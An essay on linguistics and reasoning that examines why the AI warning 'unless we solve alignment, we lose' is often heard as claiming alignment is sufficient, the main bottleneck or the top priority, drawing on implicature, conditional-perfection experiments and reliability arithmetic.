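# How emphasis on one necessary condition is heard as a claim that it is the main bottleneck

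## Four claims that are easily confused: necessary, sufficient, main bottleneck, top priority

"Unless we solve alignment, we lose" is a typical warning about artificial intelligence. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and "losing" means whatever disaster the speaker has in mind, often human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Taken literally, the sentence means that solving alignment is necessary to avoid the disaster. A listener can easily also infer that solving alignment would be enough, that it is the hardest part, or that it ought to get most of the money. The sentence states none of these further claims, though the speaker may believe them. Research on how listeners infer more than a sentence states comes from linguistics, psychology and studies of science news, and almost none of it uses sentences about AI.

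### What the words entail

Suppose people either solve alignment or don't, and either win or lose. The speaker rules out only one of the four combinations, the one where people win without solving alignment. The other three remain possible, including the one where people solve alignment and still lose.

A necessary condition is something without which the outcome does not occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door, which the owner can open without violence only by using the key. The entry also gives a definition from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, on which B is necessary for A when the absence of B is sufficient for the absence of A. By that definition, the warning that alignment is necessary for winning is also a claim that failing at alignment is sufficient for losing. Someone could easily remember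 this later as a claim that succeeding at alignment is sufficient for winning.

People who warn "unless we solve alignment, we lose" mean that we would lose because we failed to solve it. This is the explanatory reading, which the encyclopedia entry separates from the purely logical one. Logic textbooks count an "if" sentence as true whenever its first half is false. By that rule, the warning, which amounts to "if we do not solve alignment, we lose", is true whenever people do solve alignment, even if failing would have done no harm.

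Some people reject even the literal claim. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls alignment with developers sufficient but not necessary for keeping control of a system, because strong enough safety measures might control an unaligned one. It notes in a footnote that researchers dispute whether such measures could ever be strong enough for highly capable systems. This is a disagreement about AI, not a misunderstanding. Below, we assume the warning is true and consider what else it would give anyone reason to believe.

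### Sufficiency, bottleneck and priority

A sufficient condition guarantees the outcome. The main bottleneck is the necessary condition that would most raise the chance of the outcome if its own probability rose by a given amount. The top priority is the condition where the next unit of effort does the most good, given how hard each condition is to improve.

Maria wants to attend a wedding abroad, but her passport has expired. "Unless you renew your passport, you'll miss the wedding" is true, so renewing it is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because she also needs a seat on the only flight that arrives in time, and she is on the waiting list.

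The bottleneck is the seat, not the passport. Say the passport office delivers on time in 19 cases out of 20, while the waiting list clears for one passenger in three. Raising her chance of a seat by five percentage points would help her far more than raising her chance of getting the passport on time by the same amount. Her top priority also depends on what she can change. If the airline will sell her a confirmed seat for a small fee, the seat is both her bottleneck and her top priority. If nothing she does can move the waiting list, she may as well pay for express renewal. The passport is then her top priority, although the seat is still the bottleneck. The warning about the passport is true in both cases.

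In the debate about AI, people often deny that solving alignment would be sufficient. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment is usually framed as a property of individual systems, while much of the harm is likely to emerge from interactions and feedback in societies where humans and machines act together. Großmann also thinks alignment is poorly defined and, where defined, unsolvable, but the argument against sufficiency doesn't depend on those points. Someone could accept that argument and still say "unless we solve alignment, we lose" without contradicting themselves. The online essay *alignment is not all you need* is milder, listing coordination among the challenges "that remain even if we solve alignment perfectly".

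### The arithmetic

Suppose success requires n conditions, every one of them necessary and all of them together sufficient. Suppose also that they are independent, so that learning whether people have met one says nothing about the others. If the conditions have probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pn, the chance of success is their product:

P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

If one of them, pi, rises by some amount while the rest stay fixed, P rises by that amount times the product of the other probabilities, which equals P/pi. Since P is the same whichever condition one picks, the gain per unit is largest where pi is smallest. So when the conditions are independent, the main bottleneck is the one least likely to be met.

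Reliability engineers have used the same quantity for decades. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) describes the measure that Birnbaum introduced in 1969, the rate at which a whole system's reliability changes with the reliability of one part. Its example is a system that works only if all three of its parts work, with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. The importance scores are 0.9504, 0.912 and 0.9405, so the least reliable part matters most, though not by much. When every condition is close to certain, it is technically correct to call the least certain one the bottleneck, but it matters only slightly more than the others.

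The rule reverses for a system that works if any one of its parts works. No single part of such a system is necessary, and the most reliable part has the highest score, as Szajowski and Średnicka show with the same three reliabilities. If safety measures could stand in for alignment, the two would form such a system, and nobody could apply the weakest-link rule to alignment alone.

This example uses made-up numbers to show the arithmetic for three conditions on a good outcome from AI. If the chance of solving alignment is 0.5, of preventing misuse 0.8, and of achieving international coordination 0.4, then P = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16. The table shows the effect of raising each probability by 0.1 while the others stay fixed. It assumes that this increase takes twice as many resources for coordination as for either of the others.

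| Condition | Invented chance | P after a rise of 0.1 | Gain in P | Cost of the rise | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.5 | 0.192 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.032 |
| Prevention of misuse | 0.8 | 0.180 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 |
| International coordination | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 2 | 0.020 |

Coordination is the main bottleneck, but alignment is the better use of effort. This holds whenever improving coordination takes more than 1.25 times as much effort as improving alignment, because the gain from coordination is only 1.25 times as large. All three conditions are necessary, so "unless we prevent misuse, we lose" would be just as true as the warning about alignment, even though preventing misuse has the smallest gain in the table.

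*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, applies a product like this to a real question, the expected value of the future. It multiplies Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, by Flourishing, how good the future would be on average if that loss is avoided. With illustrative values of 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, one extra percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one of Surviving. The essay's preferred comparison is between equal proportional cuts in each factor's shortfall from 100%, which makes the Flourishing improvement worth 36 times as much. So even the size of a bottleneck depends on what counts as "a given rise".

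Forethought then separates this question of scale from two others: how much attention a problem already gets, and how easily more work would lead to progress. It guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these roughly cancel. It estimates that the difference in scale is about a hundredfold, but concludes only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority". That caution seems sensible, since Forethought calls tractability the least certain parameter. To get from a claim about a bottleneck to a claim about where effort should go, someone also has to estimate neglectedness and tractability.

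### When one condition affects another

The assumption that these conditions are independent is convenient but doubtful for AI. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith grants that solving alignment in his sense isn't always "enough on its own", but says it would give people safe, superintelligent help with what remains. If he is right, solving alignment would make the other conditions easier to meet.

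The invented chances in the table can stay the same while coordination succeeds 60% of the time if people solve alignment and 20% of the time if they don't. Coordination's average chance is still 0.4, but the chance of overall success is now 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24, up from the 0.16 given by multiplying the three original numbers. Raising alignment by 0.1 adds 0.048 to the chance of overall success, while raising coordination by 0.1 in both cases adds 0.040. Alignment is now the main bottleneck, even though coordination is still the condition least likely to be met.

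The influence could also run the other way, from coordination to alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe, aligned AI is possible but won't arrive without regulation. The same article cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who has written that political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety, could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Suppose coordination comes first, and people solve alignment in three-quarters of the cases where coordination succeeds and one-third of those where it fails. Every combination of outcomes then has the same probability as in the previous paragraph, and P is again 0.24. But raising coordination by 0.1 now adds 0.060, while raising alignment by 0.1 in both cases adds only 0.032, so coordination is the bottleneck once more.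 We can't identify the bottleneck from the outcome probabilities alone, because it depends on which condition influences the other.

The value of an improvement also depends on which worlds it occurs in. In the version where alignment comes first, if all the extra coordination occurs in worlds where alignment has already failed, the overall chance of coordination rises but the chance of success doesn't. Forethought gives a less extreme example. The world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they did so in the badly run world. The expected Flourishing of the future they saved is therefore 1.9%, compared with a simple average of 10% across the two worlds, so an extra point of Surviving is worth about a fifth of what it first seemed.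 Engineers treat dependence between components as a problem of its own, and *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024) proposes a measure for it.

One can reasonably argue that alignment is the bottleneck because it would make all the other conditions achievable. That argument is about how one condition affects the others, and a speaker has to make it separately, because "unless" only marks a condition as necessary.

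### What speakers imply without saying

Listeners still have reasons to hear more than the words entail. The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the term implicature for what a speaker conveys by saying something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers that she has to work. Alan understands that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so and her words don't entail it.

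Grice's explanation was that people expect each other to follow certain maxims in conversation, two of which bear on the alignment warning. The maxim of relation is to be relevant. Barb's remark about work would be irrelevant unless it bore on the party, so Alan looks for the connection and finds it. The maxim of quantity is to be as informative as required. Someone who says "some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all of them do, because a speaker who knew that they all did would be expected to say so. In Grice's best-known example, a reference for a philosophy job praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance at tutorials, and the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

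Silence about other conditions can have a similar effect. A listener might assume that the speaker knows the subject and cares how it turns out, so she would have mentioned misuse or poor coordination if they could also bring disaster. Since she mentioned only alignment, the listener might conclude that alignment is all that people need, or at least the part that matters.

A speaker can cancel such an implicature by adding words that withdraw it without contradiction. "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do" is consistent, and so is Barb's answer if she adds that she might be able to leave early. A speaker can't cancel what a sentence entails in this way. If "three" means at least three, "Alice has three children, and possibly fewer" contradicts itself.

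Cancelling therefore gives a test for the alignment warning. "Unless we solve alignment, we lose, and we may lose even if we solve it" is consistent. A speaker can also add, without contradiction, that coordination is the harder condition to meet, or that the next million dollars should go to preventing misuse. "Unless we solve alignment, we lose, but we could win without solving it" is a contradiction. So the warning means that solving alignment is necessary, and the claims that it is sufficient, the main bottleneck or the top priority are at most implicatures.

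Writers on AI sometimes explicitly cancel the suggestion that alignment is sufficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says its proposal is motivated mainly by the risk of misalignment, but adds that concentration of power, human misuse and mass unemployment would still need attention if someone solved alignment quickly. The essay *alignment is not enough* calls alignment "necessary, but not enough for AI to go well". Neither statement by itself establishes whether alignment is the main bottleneck or the top priority, so a reader who had inferred either could go on believing it.

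### The question being answered

What Barb's remark about work implies depends on what Alan asked. If he had asked what she was going to do today, "I have to work" would have implied that she was going to work, and nothing about a party. The linguist Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, builds a theory of conversation on this dependence. In her account, a remark is relevant only if it addresses the question under discussion, which it does by narrowing down the possible answers. Often nobody has asked the question aloud, and listeners have to work it out from other cues. She adds that the maxim of quantity makes a complete answer preferable to a partial one.

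The warning "unless we solve alignment, we lose" fully answers the question of whether people could win with alignment unsolved, so a listener has no need to add anything. But if the question is what it would take to win, a complete answer would list every condition, and a listener who takes the warning as complete will conclude that alignment is the only one. Linguists call this shift from "if" to "if and only if" conditional perfection.

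Someone wondering why things might go wrong may hear the same words as a claim about the main cause, much as people ordinarily call one of several contributing causes "the" cause, a habit psychologists study as causal selection. At a meeting about next year's grants, people are deciding where the money should go, so a remark about alignment will sound like a request for funds. Stressing one consideration there may resemble emphasis framing, in which a speaker shifts opinions without offering new facts. In public debate, speaker and audience often have different questions in mind, and people who read a sentence quoted in a headline never saw the question it was answering.

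A speaker can also mislead an audience this way on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicature gives the example of a prosecutor asking a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery. He replies, "I took my mother to the hospital that day," which implies that he wasn't. He may say this to mislead the jury, but if he did take her to the hospital, he has not lied. An advocate who knows that alignment is only one of several conditions could likewise let an audience believe otherwise without saying anything false. But an audience can reach the same belief when the speaker had no such aim, so the belief alone is poor evidence of what the speaker intended.

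A serious problem with explaining all this by Grice's maxims is that they predict too many implications. "Several athletes smoke" is also more informative than "some athletes smoke", yet people who say "some" rarely imply "not several". In other settings, saying less implies ignorance. In Grice's example, a man is asked where a friend lives and answers "somewhere in the South of France", which implies that he doesn't know the town.

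Silence about coordination can be interpreted in the same competing ways. The speaker may think coordination is unnecessary, may not know whether it is necessary, or may have been talking about something else. The maxims fit each interpretation equally well after the fact, but give little help in predicting which is correct. Finding out which inference people draw takes experiments.

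## From necessary to sufficient: how "unless" is heard as "if and only if"

"If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" leaves open what happens if you don't mow it, but someone who didn't would hardly expect the money. The linguists Geis and Zwicky used this example in 1971 to introduce conditional perfection, the shift from "if" to "if and only if".

The extra "only if" meaning doesn't come from the word "if" alone. In *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, Cariani and Rips imagine the offer of five dollars for mowing coming right after "If you tidy your room, I will give you five dollars". Mowing is then clearly one of two ways to earn the money. Other conditionals hardly suggest "only if" in any setting. Someone who says that if you look at a certain Canaletto painting, you will get a good idea of the Grand Canal isn't suggesting that nothing else would give you one.

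In the lawn example, mowing is sufficient for getting the money, and the listener adds that it is necessary. In the alignment warning, failing at alignment is sufficient for losing. A listener who perfects the warning adds that we can lose only by failing at alignment, which would mean that solving alignment guarantees we don't lose. The listener can therefore hear a claim that solving alignment is necessary as a claim that it is sufficient.

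### Two explanations

Cariani and Rips read Horn (2000) as comparing "if A, then B" with a stronger claim the speaker could have made, "B, no matter what". When a speaker says only that we lose if we don't solve alignment, the listener infers that she isn't prepared to say we lose regardless.

That inference is sensible, but as the linguist von Fintel pointed out in 2001, it is weaker than perfection, which is hearing "unless" as "if and only if". The listener can conclude only that solving alignment gives us some chance. Suppose people solve alignment, and in half of the futures that follow somebody uses the obedient AI to start a catastrophic war. "We lose no matter what" is then false, as Horn's listener concluded, but solving alignment still isn't enough.

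Von Fintel's own explanation, which builds on a remark by Cornulier (1983), depends on what question the speaker is answering. People usually assume that an answer is complete. If a doctor asks Lucy what she drank last night and she says "two glasses of wine", the doctor assumes that she drank nothing else. Similarly, a passenger who learns that people can take a certain seat if they are disabled or older than 70 will conclude that nobody else can.

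Suppose someone asks an expert what could make us lose, and she answers, "If we do not solve alignment, we lose." The listener could get from there to "if we solve alignment, we do not lose" as follows:

1. The listener takes the answer to be complete. If it were also true that we lose when people solve alignment but misuse AI, the expert would have said so.
2. The listener assumes that the expert knows about misuse and the other possible dangers. She must therefore have left them out because she thinks it false that they would make us lose.
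3. The listener goes from "it is false that we would lose if people misused AI" to "if people misused AI, we would not lose", and does the same for every other danger.
4. The listener assumes that these dangers, together with the case where nothing else goes wrong, cover everything that could happen once people have solved alignment.
5. It follows that if we solve alignment, we do not lose.

Any of the first four steps can fail, but step 3 seems especially doubtful for AI. On a common treatment, "if A, then B" means that B holds in every relevant possibility where A holds. Denying it means only that B fails in some of them. An expert who thinks misuse would ruin us in one case out of five would rightly reject "if people misuse AI, we lose", and she might leave misuse out of her answer for that reason. A listener who followed step 3 would conclude that misuse is harmless.

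This step assumes what philosophers call conditional excluded middle, the principle that either B would happen if A did, or B would not happen if A did. Cariani and Rips think this assumption is the most plausible way to complete von Fintel's argument. It fits seats and prices, where a condition either does or doesn't produce the result, but it fits risks poorly.

### What "unless" adds

The derivation above uses "if we do not", but the usual warning says "unless". Logic textbooks have treated the two as equivalent, while many linguists have thought "unless" is stronger. On Leslie's (2009) theory, "Every student will succeed unless he goofs off" literally means that students who don't goof off succeed and those who do fail. "No student will succeed unless he works hard" means only that those who don't work hard fail. If she were right about "every", "we lose unless we solve alignment" might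 literally mean that solving alignment is sufficient to avoid losing.

Nadathur and Lassiter, in *Unless, exceptives, and the pragmatics of conditionals*, argue that "unless" doesn't entail a sufficient condition. They quote a writer who says "The answer is no unless you ask" and then adds that the answer might still be no if you do. The addition doesn't contradict the first statement, so the suggestion that asking is enough is at most an implicature.

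They also ran an experiment, because intuitions about such sentences are shaky. They recruited 160 people online and analysed the answers of the 155 who were native speakers of English. Each trial showed 20 red and blue marbles, some with dots, and the participant had to judge a sentence about them true or false. When the sentence was "Every marble has a dot unless it is blue", every red marble had a dot. When it was "No marble has a dot unless it is blue", no red marble did. So the red marbles always fitted the sentence, and the researchers varied how many blue marbles had dots. (In some trials they swapped the colours.)

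The table gives the percentage of participants who judged each sentence true.

| Blue marbles with dots | "Every marble has a dot if it is not blue" | "Every marble has a dot unless it is blue" | "No marble has a dot if it is not blue" | "No marble has a dot unless it is blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | 60% | 6% |
| 20% to 80% | 67–79% | 41–66% | 73–81% | 73–79% |
| All | 67% | 15% | 93% | 96% |

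The middle row tests for perfection. If "every marble has a dot unless it is blue" meant that all the red marbles and none of the blue ones had dots, it would be false if even one blue marble had a dot. Participants accepted plainly false sentences only 2.4% of the time, but 41–66% of them accepted this one, so the strict theory can't be right. Still, many people rejected the sentence, and they rejected it more often than the version with "if it is not blue". With "no" in place of "every", using "unless" rather than "if not" made no difference in this row.

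In this row, acceptance of "every … unless" was lowest when only a fifth of the blue marbles had dots, even though that display comes closest to fitting "if and only if". So people can't simply have been judging how closely the display fitted the strict reading.

Participants also treated "unless" differently from "if not" when every marble had a dot, so that being blue made no difference. Two-thirds accepted "every marble has a dot if it is not blue", but only 15% accepted the sentence with "unless". Nadathur and Lassiter conclude that a speaker who uses "unless" presupposes, or takes for granted, that there is some reason not to make the plain statement, here "every marble has a dot".

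If so, "unless we solve alignment, we lose" conveys slightly more than "if we do not solve alignment, we lose". A speaker who thinks we lose either way shouldn't use "unless". But a speaker may use it only because they don't know what happens if we do solve alignment. Nadathur and Lassiter describe someone who has seen only the red marbles and says that every marble has a dot unless it is blue, "in which case I have no idea". A researcher could likewise say, "We lose unless we solve alignment, in which case I have no idea."

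Nadathur and Lassiter think "unless" encourages perfection more than "if not" does because it directs attention to the exception. "In that case" refers to a party without Xavier after "Robin will come to the party if you don't invite Xavier", but to a party with him after "Robin will come to the party unless you invite Xavier". Similarly, if someone says "We lose unless we solve alignment" and then "in that case", she is talking about a world where people have solved it. The warning leaves open what happens in that world, but the listener is now thinking about it and may assume that it ends well.

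Applying the marble results to AI takes some extrapolation. "We lose unless we solve alignment" contains no "every", but it seems to mean that in every relevant future, we lose unless we solve alignment. There is some support for treating it like a sentence with "every". The same participants also judged sentences about a single marble picked at random, such as "The selected marble has a dot unless it is blue", and Nadathur and Lassiter could not statistically distinguish the results from those for "every". "Nothing goes well unless we solve alignment" is closer to the sentences with "no". If the marble results carry over, more listeners should take solving alignment to be sufficient after "we lose unless" than after "nothing goes well unless".

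However, I don't expect the second version to remove the inference, and it may not reduce it for every negative word. Between a fifth and a quarter of participants rejected "no marble has a dot unless it is blue" when only some blue marbles had dots. Nadathur and Lassiter also can't explain why "no" cancels the usual effect of "unless". In a second experiment, with 373 people, they tested "few", which is also negative, and "unless" did lower acceptance. When 60% of the blue marbles had dots, 79% accepted the sentence with "if they are not blue" and 68% accepted the one with "unless". Participants can also count marbles, while nobody can check what happens in a future where people have solved alignment.

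That second experiment also applies to hedged warnings such as "We will probably lose unless we solve alignment", which resembles "Most marbles have a dot unless they are blue". When 80% of the red marbles had dots, 68% of participants accepted the marble sentence if 20% of the blue marbles had dots, but only 16% accepted it if 80% of the blue marbles did. This suggests that a listener will take the warning to mean that we would probably not lose if we solved alignment. A speaker who thinks that most futures with aligned AI also end badly could therefore give the wrong impression, even though she said "probably".

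### What people asked, and what the speaker knew

Von Fintel's explanation predicts that listeners will perfect a conditional more often when it answers a question about what brings about the result, and when they think the speaker knows all the possibilities. In *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, Evcen, Bale and Barner tested both predictions with videos of a woman and some buttons that play animal sounds.

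In their first experiment, Mary put on headphones and pressed a red, a blue and an orange button. Participants couldn't hear the sounds. Another person then asked her a question, and she always gave the same kind of answer, "If you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking." Participants then said whether the orange button played a dog barking too, choosing "yes", "no" or "can't tell". Mary's answer doesn't state what the orange button plays, so "can't tell" is the literal response and "no" is the perfected one.

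The question made a large difference to the answers of the 98 people the researchers analysed. When the other person asked which of the buttons would play a dog sound, 65% of responses were "no". That fell to 22% when the person asked what would happen if they pressed the blue button, and was 29% when the person asked a neutral question about what would happen if they pressed the buttons. These figures exclude the rare "yes" responses.

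The wording "which of these buttons" might suggest there is only one such button. The researchers therefore ran two follow-ups with 32 people each. The rate was 77% when the question said "which buttons" and 86% when it said "what buttons", so the original wording can't have produced the effect by itself.

Evcen and colleagues also take the result as evidence against Horn's account. On that account, Mary's answer implies that she couldn't say "you'll hear a dog barking whatever you press". That means at least one of the other two buttons doesn't produce barking, but it could be the red one, so participants would have no reason to say "no" about the orange button in particular.

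In another experiment, with 72 people, Mary always heard the question about which buttons play a dog sound, but she had sometimes tried only two of the three buttons. When she had tried all three, 72% of responses about the orange button were "no", compared with 21% when she had not tried the orange button. Participants evidently considered whether Mary's silence about a button meant anything.

The remaining experiment, with 55 people, used buttons that included triangles, blue squares and red squares. When Mary was asked whether triangles or squares would play a dog barking, she sometimes named only the blue square. In 84% of responses, participants concluded that the red square didn't play the barking, although the question hadn't distinguished between colours. Evcen and colleagues note that some people may have silently replaced the question with a more specific one.

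Nobody in these videos said "unless" or mentioned AI, but their questions are easy to compare with questions about AI risk. "What could make us lose?" is like asking which buttons bark. Someone who hears the alignment warning in reply may conclude that nothing else could. "What happens if alignment fails?" is like asking only about the blue button, so the same warning gives a listener little reason to conclude anything about misuse or war. The red square suggests a further risk when someone asks whether technical or political failures could ruin us and gets an answer only about alignment. If listeners treat this answer the way they treated the blue square, they may rule out other technical failures as well as political ones.

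The results about knowledge suggest that an audience will read more into the same warning if they think the speaker is an expert on everything that could go wrong with AI. Such a speaker is like Mary after she has tried every button. If the audience thinks an alignment researcher has never studied arms control, they will probably treat the researcher more like Mary when she has skipped a button. Often, though, an audience will know only that the speaker is "an AI expert". Evcen and colleagues suggest that listeners may assume a speaker is knowledgeable unless the context indicates otherwise. They cite research in which people under mental load took "some" to mean "not all" even when the speaker clearly didn't know whether "all" was true. Whether people also do this with conditionals is an open question.

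### Experiments where the question hardly mattered

Cariani and Rips had looked for the same effect of the question in seven experiments, each with 32 or 33 psychology students, and mostly failed to find it. In one of their stories, John has taken a test on Chapters 4 to 6 and you ask Mary about it. She says, "If John understood Chapter 5, then John did well on the test." Participants then learned, for example, that John did well, and were asked whether Mary's statement implied that he understood Chapter 5.

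This inference is a fallacy, called affirming the consequent, because John could have done well some other way. The matching fallacy, denying the antecedent, goes from "John did not understand Chapter 5" to "John did not do well". Both inferences become valid if Mary meant "if and only if". An AI example of denying the antecedent would be "If we do not solve alignment, we lose. We have solved alignment. So we will not lose." If a question about how John could have done well led people to hear Mary's answer as "if and only if", they should have accepted these inferences more often.

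In the first experiment, asking whether John did well had no effect compared with asking no question. The researchers then compared a question asking for all the ways John could have done well with one asking for all the things that could happen if he understood Chapter 5. Again they found no reliable difference, even when they excluded trials where participants misremembered the question, or when they stated that Mary knew all the ways and was willing to share them.

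Participants in the last experiment were asked what Mary intended to convey, which should have made it easier to look past the literal words. The question about John's success made them somewhat more willing to accept "if John did well, he understood Chapter 5", but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. There was no increase for "if John did not understand Chapter 5, he did not do well", which has the same form as "if we solve alignment, we do not lose". In the experiment that stressed Mary's knowledge, by contrast, only this second inference, called denying the antecedent, showed a near-significant increase. I wouldn't put much weight on either result.

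The pattern did appear in the two experiments where Mary said that her answer was complete. In one she added that this was "the ONLY way" John could have done well, and in the other she introduced her answer with "Here are ALL of them". Participants in these experiments accepted both fallacies much more often after the question about John's success. So they could reason from a complete list to "if and only if", but when Mary didn't say that her list was complete, participants doubted that it was, and their reasoning stopped at step 1 of the derivation above. When Cariani and Rips asked a further group whether Mary's answer mentioned all the ways, participants said yes on only 14.5% of trials.

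These results don't show that people rarely make the inference. In the first experiment, participants accepted the two fallacies roughly half the time, whether they had read the question or no question at all. Some may have perfected the conditional for reasons unrelated to the question, and others may have reasoned badly, but the task can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also had few participants and showed each of them only two stories per combination of question and inference, so it could have missed a modest effect.

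A third team's results fell in between. *Influence of a question-under-discussion (QUD) on the interpretation of conditionals as biconditionals* (Grusdt, Liu and Franke, 2022) set out to test von Fintel's theory, and Evcen and colleagues describe the results the team published in 2023. Participants saw simple physical scenes in which a falling block could set off a chain of events that made a lower block fall. A character called Bob said, "If the upper block falls, the lower block will fall." Participants then chose between a scene where only the upper block could make the lower block fall and one where something else could too. They chose the first slightly more often when Bob was answering "Will the lower block fall?" than when he was answering "What happens if the upper block falls?", but the effect was inconsistent.

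The methods differ in several ways that might explain the conflict:

- **The task.** In the button videos, people had to work out a fact about the world, as they would in ordinary conversation. In the stories about John, they had to judge what a statement implied. They also had to keep a question, a conditional and an extra fact in mind at once. Evcen and colleagues suggest that this may have hidden the effect.
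- **The alternatives.** There were only three buttons, all of them visible. John could have done well by guessing, by cheating or in countless other ways, so nobody would expect Mary to list them all.
- **The speaker's knowledge.** Participants watched Mary press the buttons and answered a question about what she knew. In most of the stories about John, they had no such evidence, and where they did, it was one sentence in the text.

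Cariani and Rips have some evidence that the second difference isn't the explanation, although it seems the obvious one. Some of their stories listed the alternatives, such as two brands of fertiliser that somebody might have put on the plants. In their first experiment, participants were no more likely to accept the fallacies in those stories than in the open-ended ones. They caution that they hadn't designed the experiment to test this. No experiment here changes one of these features while keeping the others fixed, and Evcen and colleagues say their own study can't settle the matter.

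Warnings about AI partly resemble both set-ups. A person who hears one usually forms a belief about the world, as in the button task, rather than judging what a statement implies. But AI could go badly in many ways, and no expert has tried them one by one. So I think the button results are good evidence that the question can matter, but not of how much it matters for alignment.

### What the listener already believes

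People can also reach "if and only if" without assuming that the speaker's answer is complete. *If and only if people were logical!* (Blochowiak, Castelain and colleagues, 2022) describes a suggestion by Franke (2009) about the sentence "If John leans out of that window any further, he'll fall." Whatever question the speaker was answering, listeners conclude that John won't fall if he doesn't lean out, because they know that people don't normally just fall out of windows.

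The same could happen with AI. Someone who assumes that new technology normally turns out fine will hear the alignment warning as describing the one thing that could prevent this, and will expect things to turn out fine once alignment is solved. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous in many ways has no such expectation. This is my application of Franke's idea, and I know of no experiment that tests it.

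This route also leads to a slightly different belief. Cariani and Rips give the example of emptying a bucket of oil on a street, which makes the street slippery. Listeners may infer that the street won't get slippery if nobody empties the bucket, without inferring that only oil could make it slippery, since rain could too. Similarly, a listener could expect things to go well once people have solved alignment, while agreeing, if asked, that a war could still ruin everything.

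Beliefs about causes also affect whether people hear "if" as "if and only if". People who learn that butter has melted readily conclude that somebody heated it, because they can hardly think of another way to melt butter. Blochowiak and colleagues compared sentences about letters, such as "if there is an A, then there is a D", with realistic sentences about causes, and concluded that people read only some of the realistic ones this way. By extension, a newcomer who has heard of no danger from AI except misalignment may be more likely than someone who works on biological weapons to think that solving misalignment is enough.

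Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke (2021), in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*, put such beliefs into a mathematical model. Their listener starts with some beliefs about how the world might be, and asks how likely the speaker would be to choose these words in each case:

P(state | words) ∝ P(words | state) × P(state)

A much simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works for the alignment warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is the only danger and a 50% chance that misuse could also ruin us. Someone asks an expert what could make us lose. If alignment is the only danger, there is a 90% chance that she gives only the alignment warning. If misuse is also a danger, that chance is 30%, because she would usually mention misuse too. After hearing only the alignment warning, the listener should put the chance that alignment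 is the only danger at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

A listener who started at 10% should end up at only 25% after hearing the same words. If the expert was asked what happens if alignment fails, she has no reason to mention misuse, whether or not it is a danger. She is then equally likely to give only the warning in both cases, so a listener who started at 50% should stay there. The same is true if she knows nothing about misuse. The question and the speaker's knowledge therefore affect how much the listener can infer from her silence, while the listener's earlier beliefs set the starting point.

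The kind of remark may also matter. *Discourse Conditions for Conditional Perfection* (Boukendour, 2025) argues that listeners reliably hear "if" as "if and only if" when a conditional commits the speaker to something, but hear ordinary assertions this way only in certain contexts. On this account, advice resists that reading because it points out a possibility rather than stating a requirement. Boukendour uses this account to explain why experiments on the question being answered conflict. It also fits the earlier studies that Cariani and Rips review, in which people accepted the two fallacies more often for promises and threats than for ordinary statements.

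Suppose a regulator tells a company, "Unless your model passes this safety test, you can't release it." The regulator controls the outcome, and a company whose model passed would feel cheated if the regulator then refused permission for another reason. A researcher who says "unless we solve alignment, we lose" doesn't control the outcome and hasn't promised anyone a good one. On Boukendour's account, listeners should be less quick to hear her warning as a guarantee.

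## From necessary to main bottleneck: what listeners infer when one cause is named

A listener may understand that solving alignment wouldn't guarantee a good outcome and still think that alignment is the condition most in doubt. This inference depends on how people explain things, not on conditional perfection. When an outcome needed several conditions, people usually mention only one, and they don't choose it at random.

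Suppose somebody drops a lit match in a barn and the barn burns down. The fire needed the match, the dry hay and oxygen, but anyone who explains the fire will mention the match. If a fire broke out in a laboratory chamber that is normally free of oxygen, people would mention the oxygen. In both cases they name the condition they didn't expect.

Psychologists call this causal selection. The legal scholars Hart and Honoré described it in 1959 in *Causation in the Law*, and Hesslow and the psychologists Hilton and Slugoski took it up in the 1980s. Many philosophers thought it a distraction. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, quote David Lewis, who had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination". On that view, the match and the oxygen are equally causes of the fire, and picking one is only a feature of conversation. A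 warning about AI is part of a conversation, so how people pick a cause still affects what an audience hears.

### Working backwards from the cause named

If people tend to name the unexpected condition, a listener can infer that the condition named was the unexpected one. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) gives the example of your flatmate Suzy, who has to pass tests in both physiology and anatomy to get into medical school. You remember that she knows one subject well and the other badly, but not which is which. Then she tells you, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" You would probably guess that anatomy was her weak subject, though she hasn't said so and she needed to pass physiology too.

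Their first experiment tested both halves of this reasoning on 154 people recruited online. Some participants watched two balls roll towards two barriers. One barrier let a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In half of the set-ups, both balls had to get through to knock a third ball through a gate. In the rest, either ball was enough. These participants then saw both balls get through and the third ball pass the gate, and chose which of the two explained it.

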